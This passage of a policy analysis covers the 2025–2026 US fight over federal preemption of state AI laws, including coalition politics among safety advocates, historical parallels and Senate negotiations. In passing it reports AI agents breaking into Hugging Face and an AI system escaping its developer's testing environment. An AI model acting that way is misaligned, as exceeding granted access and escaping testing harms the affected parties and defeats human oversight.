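| ARI, July 2026 | None under the bill's current wording | Delayed start, time limit, tighter wording |
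| Future of Life Institute, spring 2026 | None | A federal floor |

### How well Leicht's premises have held up

Leicht's case for giving up more than frontier law rests on predictions, and fourteen months of events have tested most of them.

He underestimated how much attention frontier risk would get. In October 2025 he saw "no obvious mechanisms" that would raise its political profile, but within a year more capable models and a real incident had raised it. Mythos's hacking abilities persuaded Trahan to support the June draft. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials who had sneered at AI safety a year earlier and were reconsidering because of a new frontier model. Lau and colleagues report that after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing models before release, and two House members introduced one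 requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment when she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act. By September, 26 attorneys general were asking Congress to prevent harmful superintelligence.

In 2026, ChinaTalk introduced its interview with Leicht, *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, by listing "models on the loose" and data-center protests as reasons that AI politics felt different from six months before. Leicht had also predicted that such warning shots would not be enough to produce frontier legislation. He has been right so far, as Congress has introduced several bills and passed none.

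Children's safety did draw the attention he expected. Senator Cruz voted in spring 2026 for the GUARD Act, a bill on AI companions for minors. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggested the motive was that a chatbot law would let politicians say they had acted while harder problems, such as cyberattacks and human extinction, remained unresolved.

His prediction that safety advocates would be minor partners has mostly held. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called their concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI companies, citing Leicht's point that labor and environmental groups have larger constituencies. The White House's June 2026 offer fits his theory even better, because it promised federal laws to child-safety groups and artists but nothing to safety advocates, who stood to lose the state frontier laws.

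But junior partners in a coalition can benefit from its strength. Two months after Leicht wrote, the wider coalition helped defeat preemption in the defense bill, something safety advocates could hardly have done alone. Negotiators also haven't always cut frontier provisions first. When Obernolte and Trahan shortened their draft, they dropped the sections on schools and labor data and kept the frontier rules. This is only a partial test of Leicht's argument, since frontier safety was the main purpose of their bill and Leicht was thinking of bills about children or jobs.

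The super PACs have been less powerful than Leicht feared, with one important exception. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network that favors AI safeguards, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and who lost the Democratic primary in June. Legislators considering a frontier bill will have noticed, even though one race can't show that the money decided it. Bores said the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

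The industry spent more cautiously in the general election, and with less success. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the super PACs had changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Most of the Republicans they backed then lost, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it is an interested party, and candidates lose for many reasons besides AI.

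Leicht had predicted some of this in *The Devil You Know*, published a week after his case for a deal. He argued that Fairshake had succeeded because few voters cared about cryptocurrency, but that on issues voters did care about, the threat of attack ads would be less persuasive and a politician might even gain from being targeted by the industry. He still thought money could hurt candidates allied with AI safety, and the Bores race is consistent with that. Another effect he described, congressional offices no longer returning safety groups' calls, is hard to measure.

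Leicht's advice on timing has fared worst. He expected safety advocates' bargaining position to weaken as AI became more political, but the offers have improved. In October 2025, Ball offered two disclosure duties in exchange for preempting four broad categories of state law. By June 2026, House sponsors were offering licensed audits and $100 million a year for CAISI in exchange for preempting state laws on model development. By July, they had added emergency powers to stop a dangerous model and were seeking to preempt little beyond state frontier laws. After the midterms, Trahan went further with a plan that would let more protective state laws survive. Leicht himself has adjusted, and the bill he praised in July would preempt much less state law than the deal he had proposed.

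But none of these offers has become law, and Leicht's warning against delay still holds. Frontier models have become much more capable since he wrote, and the June order against Fable showed how the government acts without a statute designed for the purpose. Still, an early deal on Ball's terms would have done little about that. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a federal law with similar disclosure duties would probably not have stopped them. The deal would have kept New York from enacting the RAISE Act and might have blocked much of the Illinois law, leaving Congress with fewer state rules to copy and companies with less reason to want a national standard.

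## What would a deal cost safety advocates among their allies?

Safety advocates would probably lose much of the help they now get from other groups if they agreed to a deal that gave up state laws on child safety, consumer protection or work. They would probably lose far less of it if the deal were limited to frontier laws. These are forecasts, because no safety group has yet endorsed a bill that would take away laws its allies support, and no group is known to have publicly cut ties with another over preemption. Earlier fights over chemicals and privacy suggest that allies can recover from such a quarrel, though neither fight closely resembles this one.

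### How a coalition comes apart

Allies would object first to the loss of state laws. When the House draft appeared in June 2026, Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, complained that it traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Haworth was criticizing two members of Congress, but a safety group that had endorsed the draft would have invited the same complaint from people it still needed to work with.

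The coalition against preemption is informal, so allies who felt cheated could leave it without announcing anything. They could stop passing on what they hear from Senate offices, or stop asking their friends in Congress for favors. Safety advocates depend on such help. In May 2025 Encode led a campaign by 77 organizations against the moratorium together with Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance. Fewer offices would have read the same letter from Encode alone.

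Some of the votes at stake belong to Democrats who listen to labor and consumer groups. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, rejected the June draft. Its members added that many of the organizations they had consulted, which included unions and civil-society groups, agreed that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Endorsements from safety groups would have done little to change those members' minds.

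Harms-focused groups also sometimes defend frontier laws directly. The Tech Oversight Project, best known for its work on other technology issues, released a survey in which 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents opposed his "efforts to weaken California's AI laws governing catastrophic risk". The wording was so loaded that the result is weak evidence of public opinion, but releasing a poll on catastrophic risk is the kind of help that safety advocates could lose.

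The loss would matter most when the next frontier bill came up. With states largely barred from regulating frontier AI, safety advocates would have to return to Congress to tighten the federal rules, and they would need Democratic votes. A union that had lost its own state law in the previous deal might oppose the new bill or demand major concessions in return for its support.

Allies might also make their own deals. If a parents' group expects safety advocates to trade away chatbot laws, it has a reason to negotiate first, and the White House's June 2026 offer of online-safety laws in exchange for preemption gave such groups a deal to pursue. Months earlier, child-safety advocates who had fought preemption in the defense bill had written directly to Trump in the Institute for Family Studies' *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). That was legitimate, but supporters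 of preemption have noticed that these groups have their own interests. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal in spring 2026 that a deal would require child-safety advocates to negotiate, and that everybody could "claim to have won something".

So far these advocates have been hard to win over. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that they were uncomfortable with overriding state laws even in a package that included the Kids Online Safety Act. Some have been just as wary of AI companies. In March 2026, EPIC (2026) and a group of child-safety advocates asked OpenAI to withdraw a California ballot measure on children and AI. They thought its protections were too narrow and objected to its limits on families' right to sue. Separate deals are a real risk, but that risk doesn't justify AI safety advocates abandoning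 their allies first.

### The price of being seen to negotiate

In his October 2025 case for a broad deal, Leicht warned that negotiating could hurt safety advocates even if the deal collapsed. An offer shows a group's allies which laws it is willing to give up, and they will remember that after the bill fails, so safety advocates could end up with no federal law and fewer allies.

Trahan's experience shows how quickly this can happen. In mid-May 2026, Punchbowl News and Politico reported on her talks with Obernolte. On May 21, two weeks before the public saw a draft, the Tech Oversight Project (2026) and more than 40 other groups asked her to leave the talks and publicly promise not to support any federal AI bill that preempted state law. They reminded her that she had helped them defeat the 2025 moratorium and that parents who had lost children trusted her. They wrote that a deal would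 "irrevocably mar" her record. The signers included a teachers' union and several child-safety groups, but also Encode and the Future of Life Institute. Safety advocates therefore helped impose the kind of penalty that Leicht had warned them about.

"Irrevocably" was probably too strong. Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the preemption clause, Public Knowledge endorsed the result, and by November Trahan was proposing to leave more protective state laws in place. A member of Congress also has more ways to repair a relationship than an advocacy group does, because she can rewrite the bill.

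To address this problem, Leicht advised doing none of the early work in public. Safety organizations with looser ties to the coalition would signal that they were open to a deal, and researchers would publish a counterproposal. Groups with closer ties would never have to commit themselves, and could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the bill.

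Allies would judge the two parts of this advice very differently. Exploring terms in private is normal, and keeping quiet about an idea that is later dropped harms nobody. But a group that tells a union it has reservations, while telling Congress it will not act on them, is deceiving the union. The union would probably find out, since the same congressional staff talk to both groups. Leicht also published the plan in his newsletter, so any ally who has read it has a reason to distrust mild reservations from a safety group.

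Secrecy has another drawback even when nobody lies. If talks leak, allies learn of them from a reporter and assume the worst about terms they haven't seen. They also have reason to complain that nobody consulted them, as Common Sense Media did about the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. Telling two or three allied groups early makes a leak somewhat more likely but much less harmful.

Leicht also argued against refusing a deal in order to keep the coalition together, writing that cohesion alone "doesn't buy policy wins anyways". The record in Congress supports him. After preemption failed for the second time, in December 2025, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* observed that a coalition from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders had "held strong", but it held because its members opposed the same thing. In their May 2025 letter against the moratorium,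 Demand Progress (2025) and its co-signers acknowledged that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" on other parts of the budget bill. A coalition that broad can block a bill much more easily than it can agree on what an auditor of frontier models should check.

Waiting is also risky. Bullock, who opposed the June draft as written, argued that without a statute the executive branch would keep handling dangerous models case by case, and that "continuing to do nothing indefinitely is no longer a defensible course of action". A safety group that turns down every deal to keep its allies may keep them and still have no statute in place when the first catastrophe happens.

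But the coalition has shaped bills as well as blocked them. An economic-policy group helped sponsor SB 53, and widespread objections helped turn the June draft into the narrower FRONTIER Act. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had supported the draft, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the improved bill. If the safety groups had endorsed the draft in June, its sponsors would have had less reason to change it.

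### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when backing a bill would be worth the risk. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the chance of passage that a group's support adds, and *G* the net gain from the law, after subtracting the value of the state laws it displaces. Let *c* be the chance that the group's support loses it its allies, and *D* the value of their future help, on the same scale as *G*. Backing the bill pays if

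*p* × *G* > *c* × *D*

| Invented case | *p* | *G* | Expected gain | *c* | *D* | Expected cost | Does backing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad clause | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | No |
| Frontier-only clause, equally likely to pass | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Frontier-only clause, industry loses interest | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | No, narrowly |

Backing the bill with the broad clause is a mistake, even though the law would be worth more to the group than its allies' help (10 against 6). The group would take a 50% risk of losing its allies to raise the bill's chance of passage by only 20 percentage points. Its support would have to add more than 30 points to justify that risk. With the frontier-only clause, anything above 6 points is enough.

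The last row shows the main worry about narrow bills. Companies want relief from many kinds of state law, so they may not lobby hard for a clause that displaces only three statutes. If support from safety groups then adds only 5 points, even a small risk to the coalition is too much.

It is easy to overestimate *p*, which is only the part of a bill's chance of becoming law that a group's support adds. If a bill has a 10 percent chance with the group's support, that support added at most 10 points. In late September 2026, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. A group that endorsed a broad deal at that point would have risked its friendships for a very small increase in the bill's chances.

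The formula's cost is the same whether or not the bill passes, which follows Leicht's point about failed deals. This is a simplification, since allies will surely be angrier if they lose a law than if they nearly lose one. The value of *D* could also change, because a federal law barring new state rules on frontier disclosure and audits would make allies' help worth less to safety advocates in state capitals and more in Congress.

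*G* depends on what a group cares about. A safety advocate who also thinks chatbot laws protect children should subtract the loss of those laws from *G*, even if no parents' group ever finds out who supported the deal. This makes a broad preemption clause look even worse.

The same method can test the advice to negotiate in secret. Suppose open talks carry a 30 percent chance of losing allies, while secret talks carry a 10 percent chance if they stay secret and a 60 percent chance if they leak. Secrecy is then better only if the chance of a leak is below 40 percent. The press reported the talks between Trahan and Obernolte about three weeks before their draft was public, and talks involving several offices, companies and advocacy groups would be at least as hard to hide. Secrecy would matter less for a frontier-only clause, because allies would resent it less.

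Some safety groups also have more to lose than others. A research institute that signs few coalition letters has little to lose, while Encode, which has led campaigns alongside parents' groups, has a lot. That is why Leicht wanted the less committed groups to go first. But a union may hold all safety groups responsible for what one of them has done. Environmental groups had a similar problem in 2013.

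### The chemicals law of 2016

Before 2016, the main federal law on industrial chemicals was the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. It had led to testing of only about 200 of some 85,000 registered chemicals. States filled part of the gap. For instance, California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure, required warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. In 2009, environmental and health groups launched the coalition Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families to campaign for a stronger federal law. It grew to about 450 organizations. Its founders included the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a large group known for working with business.

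In May 2013, Senators Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, and David Vitter, a Republican, introduced a compromise bill that would have overridden many state rules. EDF supported it, but the coalition did not. Truthout's *The Chemical Industry Divides an Environmental Coalition into Disarray*, a hostile account of the deal, reports that when Richard Denison lobbied for the bill, Senate staff could not be sure whose view they were hearing, because he was both an EDF scientist and a spokesperson for the coalition. It adds that the industry's chief lobbyist could now tell senators that "reasonable" environmentalists supported the bill, which made the other groups look extreme.

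State officials opposed the preemption clause for three years. California's attorney general's office objected that the 2013 bill "cripples the police powers" the state used to protect public health. In January 2016, attorneys general from twelve states, including California, New York and Iowa, wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate committees about preemption (State attorneys general, 2016). Four months later, environmental officials from six states were still asking Congress to reconsider the wording (Washington Department of Ecology, *State environmental officials call on Congress to respect states’ role in chemical*, 2016).

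The final law, which President Obama signed in June 2016, preempted much less state regulation than the 2013 bill would have. EDF's *What is Preempted and Not Preempted* (2016) explains that the law preempts state restrictions one chemical at a time, and only when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acts on that chemical. States can't add new restrictions while the agency studies a high-priority chemical, but this pause lasts at most three and a half years and ends early if the agency misses its deadline. Once the agency finds a chemical safe or restricts it, the law preempts state restrictions on the same uses and risks, with some exceptions. It never preempts requirements to report or disclose information about chemicals.

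The law also preserves state restrictions from before April 22, 2016, and protects Proposition 65 and a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals. States can apply for waivers, which EPA must grant during the pause if certain conditions are met, according to the agency's *Highlights of Key Provisions in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. Senator Barbara Boxer of California told the Senate that negotiators had made these waivers easier to get and had exempted the first ten chemicals from preemption until EPA issued its final rules (Congressional Record, 2016).

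Negotiators had found several ways to avoid removing a state protection before a federal one was ready. The FRONTIER Act includes none of them, and it would preempt the kind of state disclosure rule that the chemicals law left alone.

The groups remained split to the end. EDF called the law "a major advance for public health". Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families wrote in *Final chemical reform bill headed for votes this week* that the bill had improved substantially since 2013 but still fell short of what most health and environmental organizations could endorse. Ken Cook of the Environmental Working Group wrote in *Chemical Reform Law Falls Short in Protecting Public Health, Environment* (2016) that the chemical companies had cause to celebrate and that everyone else "should be mad as hell".

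They also disagreed about tactics. Andy Igrejas, the coalition's director, thought Tom Udall, the Democratic senator who had taken over the bill, had thrown away bargaining power by making clear that he would stick with Vitter whether or not the text improved. Udall replied that every big environmental law had required getting "everybody at the table", as E&E News' *Perplexing longtime allies, son of legendary environmentalist defends negotiations with chemicals industry* reported. We can't know who was right about that, but the coalition took part in the negotiations without endorsing the bill, and the preemption clause got much narrower, so refusing to endorse the bill evidently did not keep it out of the talks.

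The split did not last. By August 2017, fourteen months after the signing, EDF was among several groups suing the Trump administration's EPA for weakening the rules that put the law into effect. The Natural Resources Defense Council's (NRDC's) *Opening Brief of Petitioners* (2018) lists EDF alongside NRDC, the Environmental Working Group and Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families. In it, the organizations that had celebrated the law and those that had condemned it jointly argued that the government should carry it out properly. They were still petitioners together when the court ruled in 2019, according to NRDC's *Court Puts EPA in Check on Flawed Toxic Chemical Regulations*.

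A common enemy made this reconciliation easier, and a shared lawsuit doesn't prove that anyone had forgiven EDF. The lawsuit also points to another risk, that an agency may apply the law in ways that undercut the deal. E&E News reported in 2018 that the two Senate sponsors had fallen out over how the agency was applying the law, and that Vitter was by then lobbying for the chemical industry. Vitter said he had wanted precise wording partly because he expected a left-leaning administration to apply it. EDF had damaged its standing in the coalition in 2013, and in 2018 it was in court trying to get what it had bargained for. Much of the FRONTIER Act's value would likewise depend on the Commerce Department, so *G* could shrink after safety advocates had already lost allies over the bill.

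### The privacy bill of 2022

Congress came close to passing a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), commentators saw new compromises in the bill on whether to override state privacy laws and whether to let individuals sue, two questions that had sunk earlier bills.

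Most of the national advocacy groups accepted the compromise. On August 25, EPIC (2022) and 47 other organizations sent Speaker Nancy Pelosi a letter asking for a full House vote. Public Knowledge, one of the signers, published an extract in which the groups accepted that "some compromise is necessary" and described the bill's preemption as limited. A commentary excerpted in EPIC's *Dear Speaker Pelosi* (2022) called the letter "an unprecedented consensus" among civil-rights, privacy and consumer organizations, though it noted a couple of absences.

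The opposition came mainly from California, which had the strongest state privacy law. Attorney General Rob Bonta and ten colleagues asked for a federal law that "creates a floor, not a ceiling", according to IAPP's *State attorneys general oppose preemption in proposed American Data Privacy and Protection* (2022). The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022), the new state body that enforced California's law, opposed the bill in a unanimous board vote. Pelosi, also a Californian, then declined to back the bill, saying that Governor Newsom and others had told her it would not guarantee Californians the same protections as state law, according to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022). The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her statement "a potential death knell".

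Congress never settled how much state law the bill would displace. The version that reached the House would have overridden state provisions "covered by" the federal ones, as Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* explains. That is close to one-to-one preemption. California still fought it, because state officials thought their own rules were stronger and wanted to be free to improve them. In December 2022, 23 organizations were still asking Pelosi for a vote, in the Consumer Federation of America's *Request to Advance H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act*, but the House never held one.

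These groups had publicly accepted the loss of state laws and got nothing for it, which is the outcome Leicht warned about. There is little sign that it hurt them. At least seven signers of the August 2022 letter, including the Consumer Federation of America, Common Cause and the Communications Workers of America, also signed Demand Progress's June 2026 letter against the House AI draft. Fairplay, another 2022 signer, joined the letter that urged Trahan to walk away. Bonta, who had been on the other side in 2022, was also fighting AI preemption by 2025.

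The 48 groups may have drawn far less anger than EDF did in 2013 partly because they moved together, while EDF moved alone. Unions and consumer groups had signed the same letter as everyone else, so they had nobody to accuse of selling them out. Safety groups considering a deal are more like EDF, unless they can bring some harms-focused groups with them.

The list of signers also shows that accepting preemption once doesn't commit a group to accepting it again. These organizations seem to have judged each bill by its terms. They accepted a privacy deal in 2022 because they thought the federal rules were strong, and several rejected an AI deal in 2026 because they thought the federal rules didn't make up for the loss of state laws.

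### How close are the parallels?

Both cases resemble a frontier-only deal more than a broad one. EDF gave up state chemicals laws for a federal one, and the privacy groups would have given up state privacy laws for a federal one. Neither case involved one movement trading away another movement's laws, as safety advocates would if they accepted broad preemption in return for frontier rules. The quick recovery after 2016 is therefore mildly encouraging about a narrow deal, but it is almost no help in predicting how a parents' group would react to losing its chatbot law in exchange for audits of bioweapon risk.

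The environmental groups also had stronger ties to one another. They had campaigned on the same subject for years and shared most of their goals, while many of the groups fighting AI preemption have little in common besides that fight. A union that stops trusting a safety group may not need that group's help with a lawsuit a year later.

States that acted first may also oppose a deal. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe how Congress overrode state rules on car pollution in 1967 but let California, which already had rules, apply for a waiver. The chemicals law made similar allowances. The privacy bill did not go far enough for California, and the state's objections reached the Speaker of the House. California's attorney general has already asked Congress not to preempt SB 53, so safety advocates could face determined opposition from the state even if they kept every parents' group and union on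 their side.

### Has anyone broken ranks?

The public record from 2025 and 2026 shows plenty of disagreement between safety groups and their allies over preemption, but no break. The closest to a break is the pressure on Trahan, a member of Congress. Through June 2026, safety organizations mostly sided with their allies. The Alliance for Secure AI signed the coalition letter that Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced on June 18. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped publicize the state lawmakers' letter against the draft. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led that letter, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*.

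Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the May letter to Trahan but not the June one. That doesn't show they are warming to preemption, since Fairplay is missing from the June list too and nobody thinks its position has softened. Groups miss letters for ordinary reasons, such as a short deadline or an objection to one paragraph.

July was a better test of whether allies punish every departure from the common line. Encode had asked Trahan in May to reject any deal that preempted state law, and the Alliance had signed a letter in June that called for a federal floor. Within weeks, both praised the FRONTIER Act, which would set a ceiling on frontier rules. No ally is known to have objected publicly. Americans for Responsible Innovation stayed closer to the coalition's position by criticizing the preemption clause, but it also thanked the sponsors and did not attack the groups that had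 praised the bill more.

This is some evidence that *c* is small for a clause as narrow as the FRONTIER Act's, but not strong evidence, because both groups stopped short of a full endorsement and the bill then sat in committee, where nobody had to work to stop it. Allies might react differently to a safety group that lobbied for the bill just before a vote. They might also have reacted already without leaving a public trace. An advocacy group that had stopped trusting Encode would probably leave it out of strategy calls rather than issue a press release.

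## Can a frontier-only bill pass without broader preemption?

A frontier-only bill could pass, but probably not soon. Most supporters of preemption want relief from state AI laws in general, and a narrow clause would give them little of it. Anthropic has accepted preemption limited to frontier safety if the federal law is strong. President Trump has kept asking for broader preemption, and he will still have a veto when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

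### Who would gain from a narrow clause

Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would follow one set of rules instead of three on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. But a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications would still have to give Colorado applicants notices and explanations, and a start-up with a companion chatbot would still have to follow California's chatbot rules. Neither company would gain anything from the bill, so neither has a reason to lobby for it.

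Even OpenAI would gain less than it might seem, because the three state frontier laws are so similar. A frontier developer would mainly gain protection from stricter state laws later, and would get little protection from lawsuits. Florida, which was already suing OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, sought in September 2026 to bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. A frontier-only clause that left generally applicable laws in place would probably not stop such a case.

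States also keep adding laws that a narrow clause would not preempt. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety that month and later 13 more on AI. One requires companion-chatbot operators to undergo outside child-safety audits, and another prohibits employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline workers. Such laws make broad preemption more valuable to businesses, but they don't add to the value of frontier-only preemption. Newsom also signed two laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Those are closer to what the FRONTIER Act covers, and a company might argue that the Act's audit clause preempts parts of them.

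According to the Carnegie Endowment, federal regulation is most likely when supporters of regulation can compromise with an industry that fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal one. This description fits AI law as a whole better than frontier safety, where three states have nearly the same law. The endowment also finds that differences between state laws usually aren't enough to bring about preemption. But it thinks the best time for a deal is after conflicting state laws start to multiply and before they become entrenched. Frontier safety may be close to that point.

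Supporters of broad preemption may have a reason to oppose a narrow bill. Federal frontier rules are one of the few things they can offer Democrats in exchange for displacing other state laws, and passing those rules with a narrow preemption clause would leave them with less to trade. But the federal duties would fall on only a few companies, so most businesses would lose nothing directly. A narrow bill could therefore pass with the support of the large developers if other businesses stayed neutral.

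### What the White House and Republican leaders have asked for

In December 2025, Trump, Senator Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce all supported a moratorium on state and local AI rules (S&P Global, 2025). The White House was still pursuing a broad package the following summer. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) describes reports that Trump met with Republican senators, including Cruz and Blackburn, on July 20 to try to advance an AI bill covering many subjects, with the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act as its main attraction. Three days later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trump does not appear to have endorsed.

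The White House can wait because it has ways to act without Congress. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts the Colorado lawsuit as the first win for the task force that Trump's December 2025 order created. On the day the Justice Department intervened, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI Act, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. The victory was modest, since legislators were already preparing to replace the law, but the administration won it without conceding anything to Democrats.

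Trump also has a voluntary alternative to federal frontier rules. On September 29, 2026, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on frontier safety. It commits participating companies to internal controls, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Lau and colleagues report that he had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month. If the accord satisfies him, he has less reason to sign a law requiring audits, especially one that leaves most state AI laws in force.

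His position could still change. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after Anthropic announced Mythos, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI. Within weeks of the House draft's release, the administration had used export controls to force one of Anthropic's models off the market. Officials who had to improvise with export controls might want a proper legal procedure enough to accept a narrow preemption clause, though none is known to have said so.

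Congressional Republicans are divided over preemption. Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations* (2025) reported during the moratorium fight that Cruz wanted only light regulation. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said AI's long-term development would require "a consistent policy throughout the United States", while Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called the moratorium "a huge giveaway to some of the worst corporate actors out there." Hawley objected to protecting companies from state law, so he might accept a narrow clause more readily. But support for frontier rules among Senate Republicans is limited. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate.

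### What AI companies, investors and trade groups want

Even in 2025, AI companies did not all ask for the same thing. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found that Microsoft and Anthropic had not mentioned preemption in their policy submissions, and Amazon had complained about a "growing patchwork" of AI rules without explicitly asking Congress to override them. American Edge, a lobbying group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, said it was spending at least $1 million on ads supporting the moratorium.

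Investors also have reasons to want broad preemption. Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, invests in many companies that build products on other companies' models. Few companies in its portfolio will train a frontier model, so a preemption clause limited to frontier safety would do almost nothing for them.

Trade groups represent many such businesses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include several of the largest technology companies, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. The association has an interest in the outcome, and its estimate covers a broad moratorium. Preempting three similar frontier laws would save only a tiny fraction of the true amount, so the estimate is an argument for broad preemption.

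OpenAI published a blueprint for federal frontier rules on June 2, 2026. It proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A law that only copied the state frontier laws would need a preemption clause no wider than those laws. OpenAI's position is therefore compatible with frontier-only preemption, though the company might also accept something broader.

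OpenAI takes the same approach with states, trying to align them around a common baseline. If enough states pass matching laws, the company will get much of the benefit of a national standard without an act of Congress. A preemption clause would add protection against any state that later went further.

Anthropic, by contrast, has backed successively stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, according to Lau and colleagues, and was the first major AI lab to endorse the Illinois law. Its head of state and local government relations said the company wanted state laws to set much higher safety standards for the most advanced models.

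In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes limiting preemption to specific functions that Congress has expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. States would keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law. Courts would have to resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states, and complying with federal rules would not protect a company from liability under other state laws.

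Anthropic's terms are narrower than the FRONTIER Act's in one important respect, because they would rule out implied preemption, which the Act leaves open. If Congress adopted Anthropic's wording, a company could not use implied preemption to challenge a state ban on releasing dangerous models.

Anthropic wants a lot in return for preemption. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework, chief executive Dario Amodei argued that disclosure laws were no longer enough. He proposed mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also called for evaluators inside AI labs and a government power to block risky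 training. These proposals affect state law mainly through Anthropic's condition for preemption, since a federal law that included them would require far more than any state does.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture". The White House may therefore be least willing to agree to the federal duties that would persuade Anthropic to accept preemption.

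| Who | What they have asked for | Position on a frontier-only clause |
|---|---|---|
| White House | A broad override, paired in 2026 with online-safety bills | No known acceptance |
| Cruz | A broad moratorium in 2025; a bill on catastrophic risks in 2026 | Unclear, because the bill's text is not public |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | A broad moratorium in 2025 | No known acceptance |
| American Edge | The 2025 moratorium | No known acceptance |
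| OpenAI | A federal framework built from state laws | Compatible with its blueprint |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing and other strong federal rules | Accepts one if the federal law is strong |

### The Senate talks

The best test of what Republican leaders would accept is a negotiation among three senators: Majority Leader John Thune of South Dakota; Cruz, whose committee would handle the bill; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune had worked with Klobuchar on an AI bill before. As majority leader, he could bring a finished bill to the Senate floor, which the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act can't do.

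The three senators came close to proposing a bill in July 2026, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek or issue injunctions. That objection is in tension with Amodei's call for a power to block dangerous models. But he had also asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favoritism, and the department had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw a model.

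Cruz had scheduled a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it, but cancelled it before the August recess. He said he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). He may have wanted to spend the committee's limited time on a more popular subject. But the White House was also trying to combine child safety with broader preemption that summer, so the delay kept a larger deal possible.

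The talks revived in September. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The most detailed account of its terms came from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides and a lobbyist:

- Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, meaning that they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
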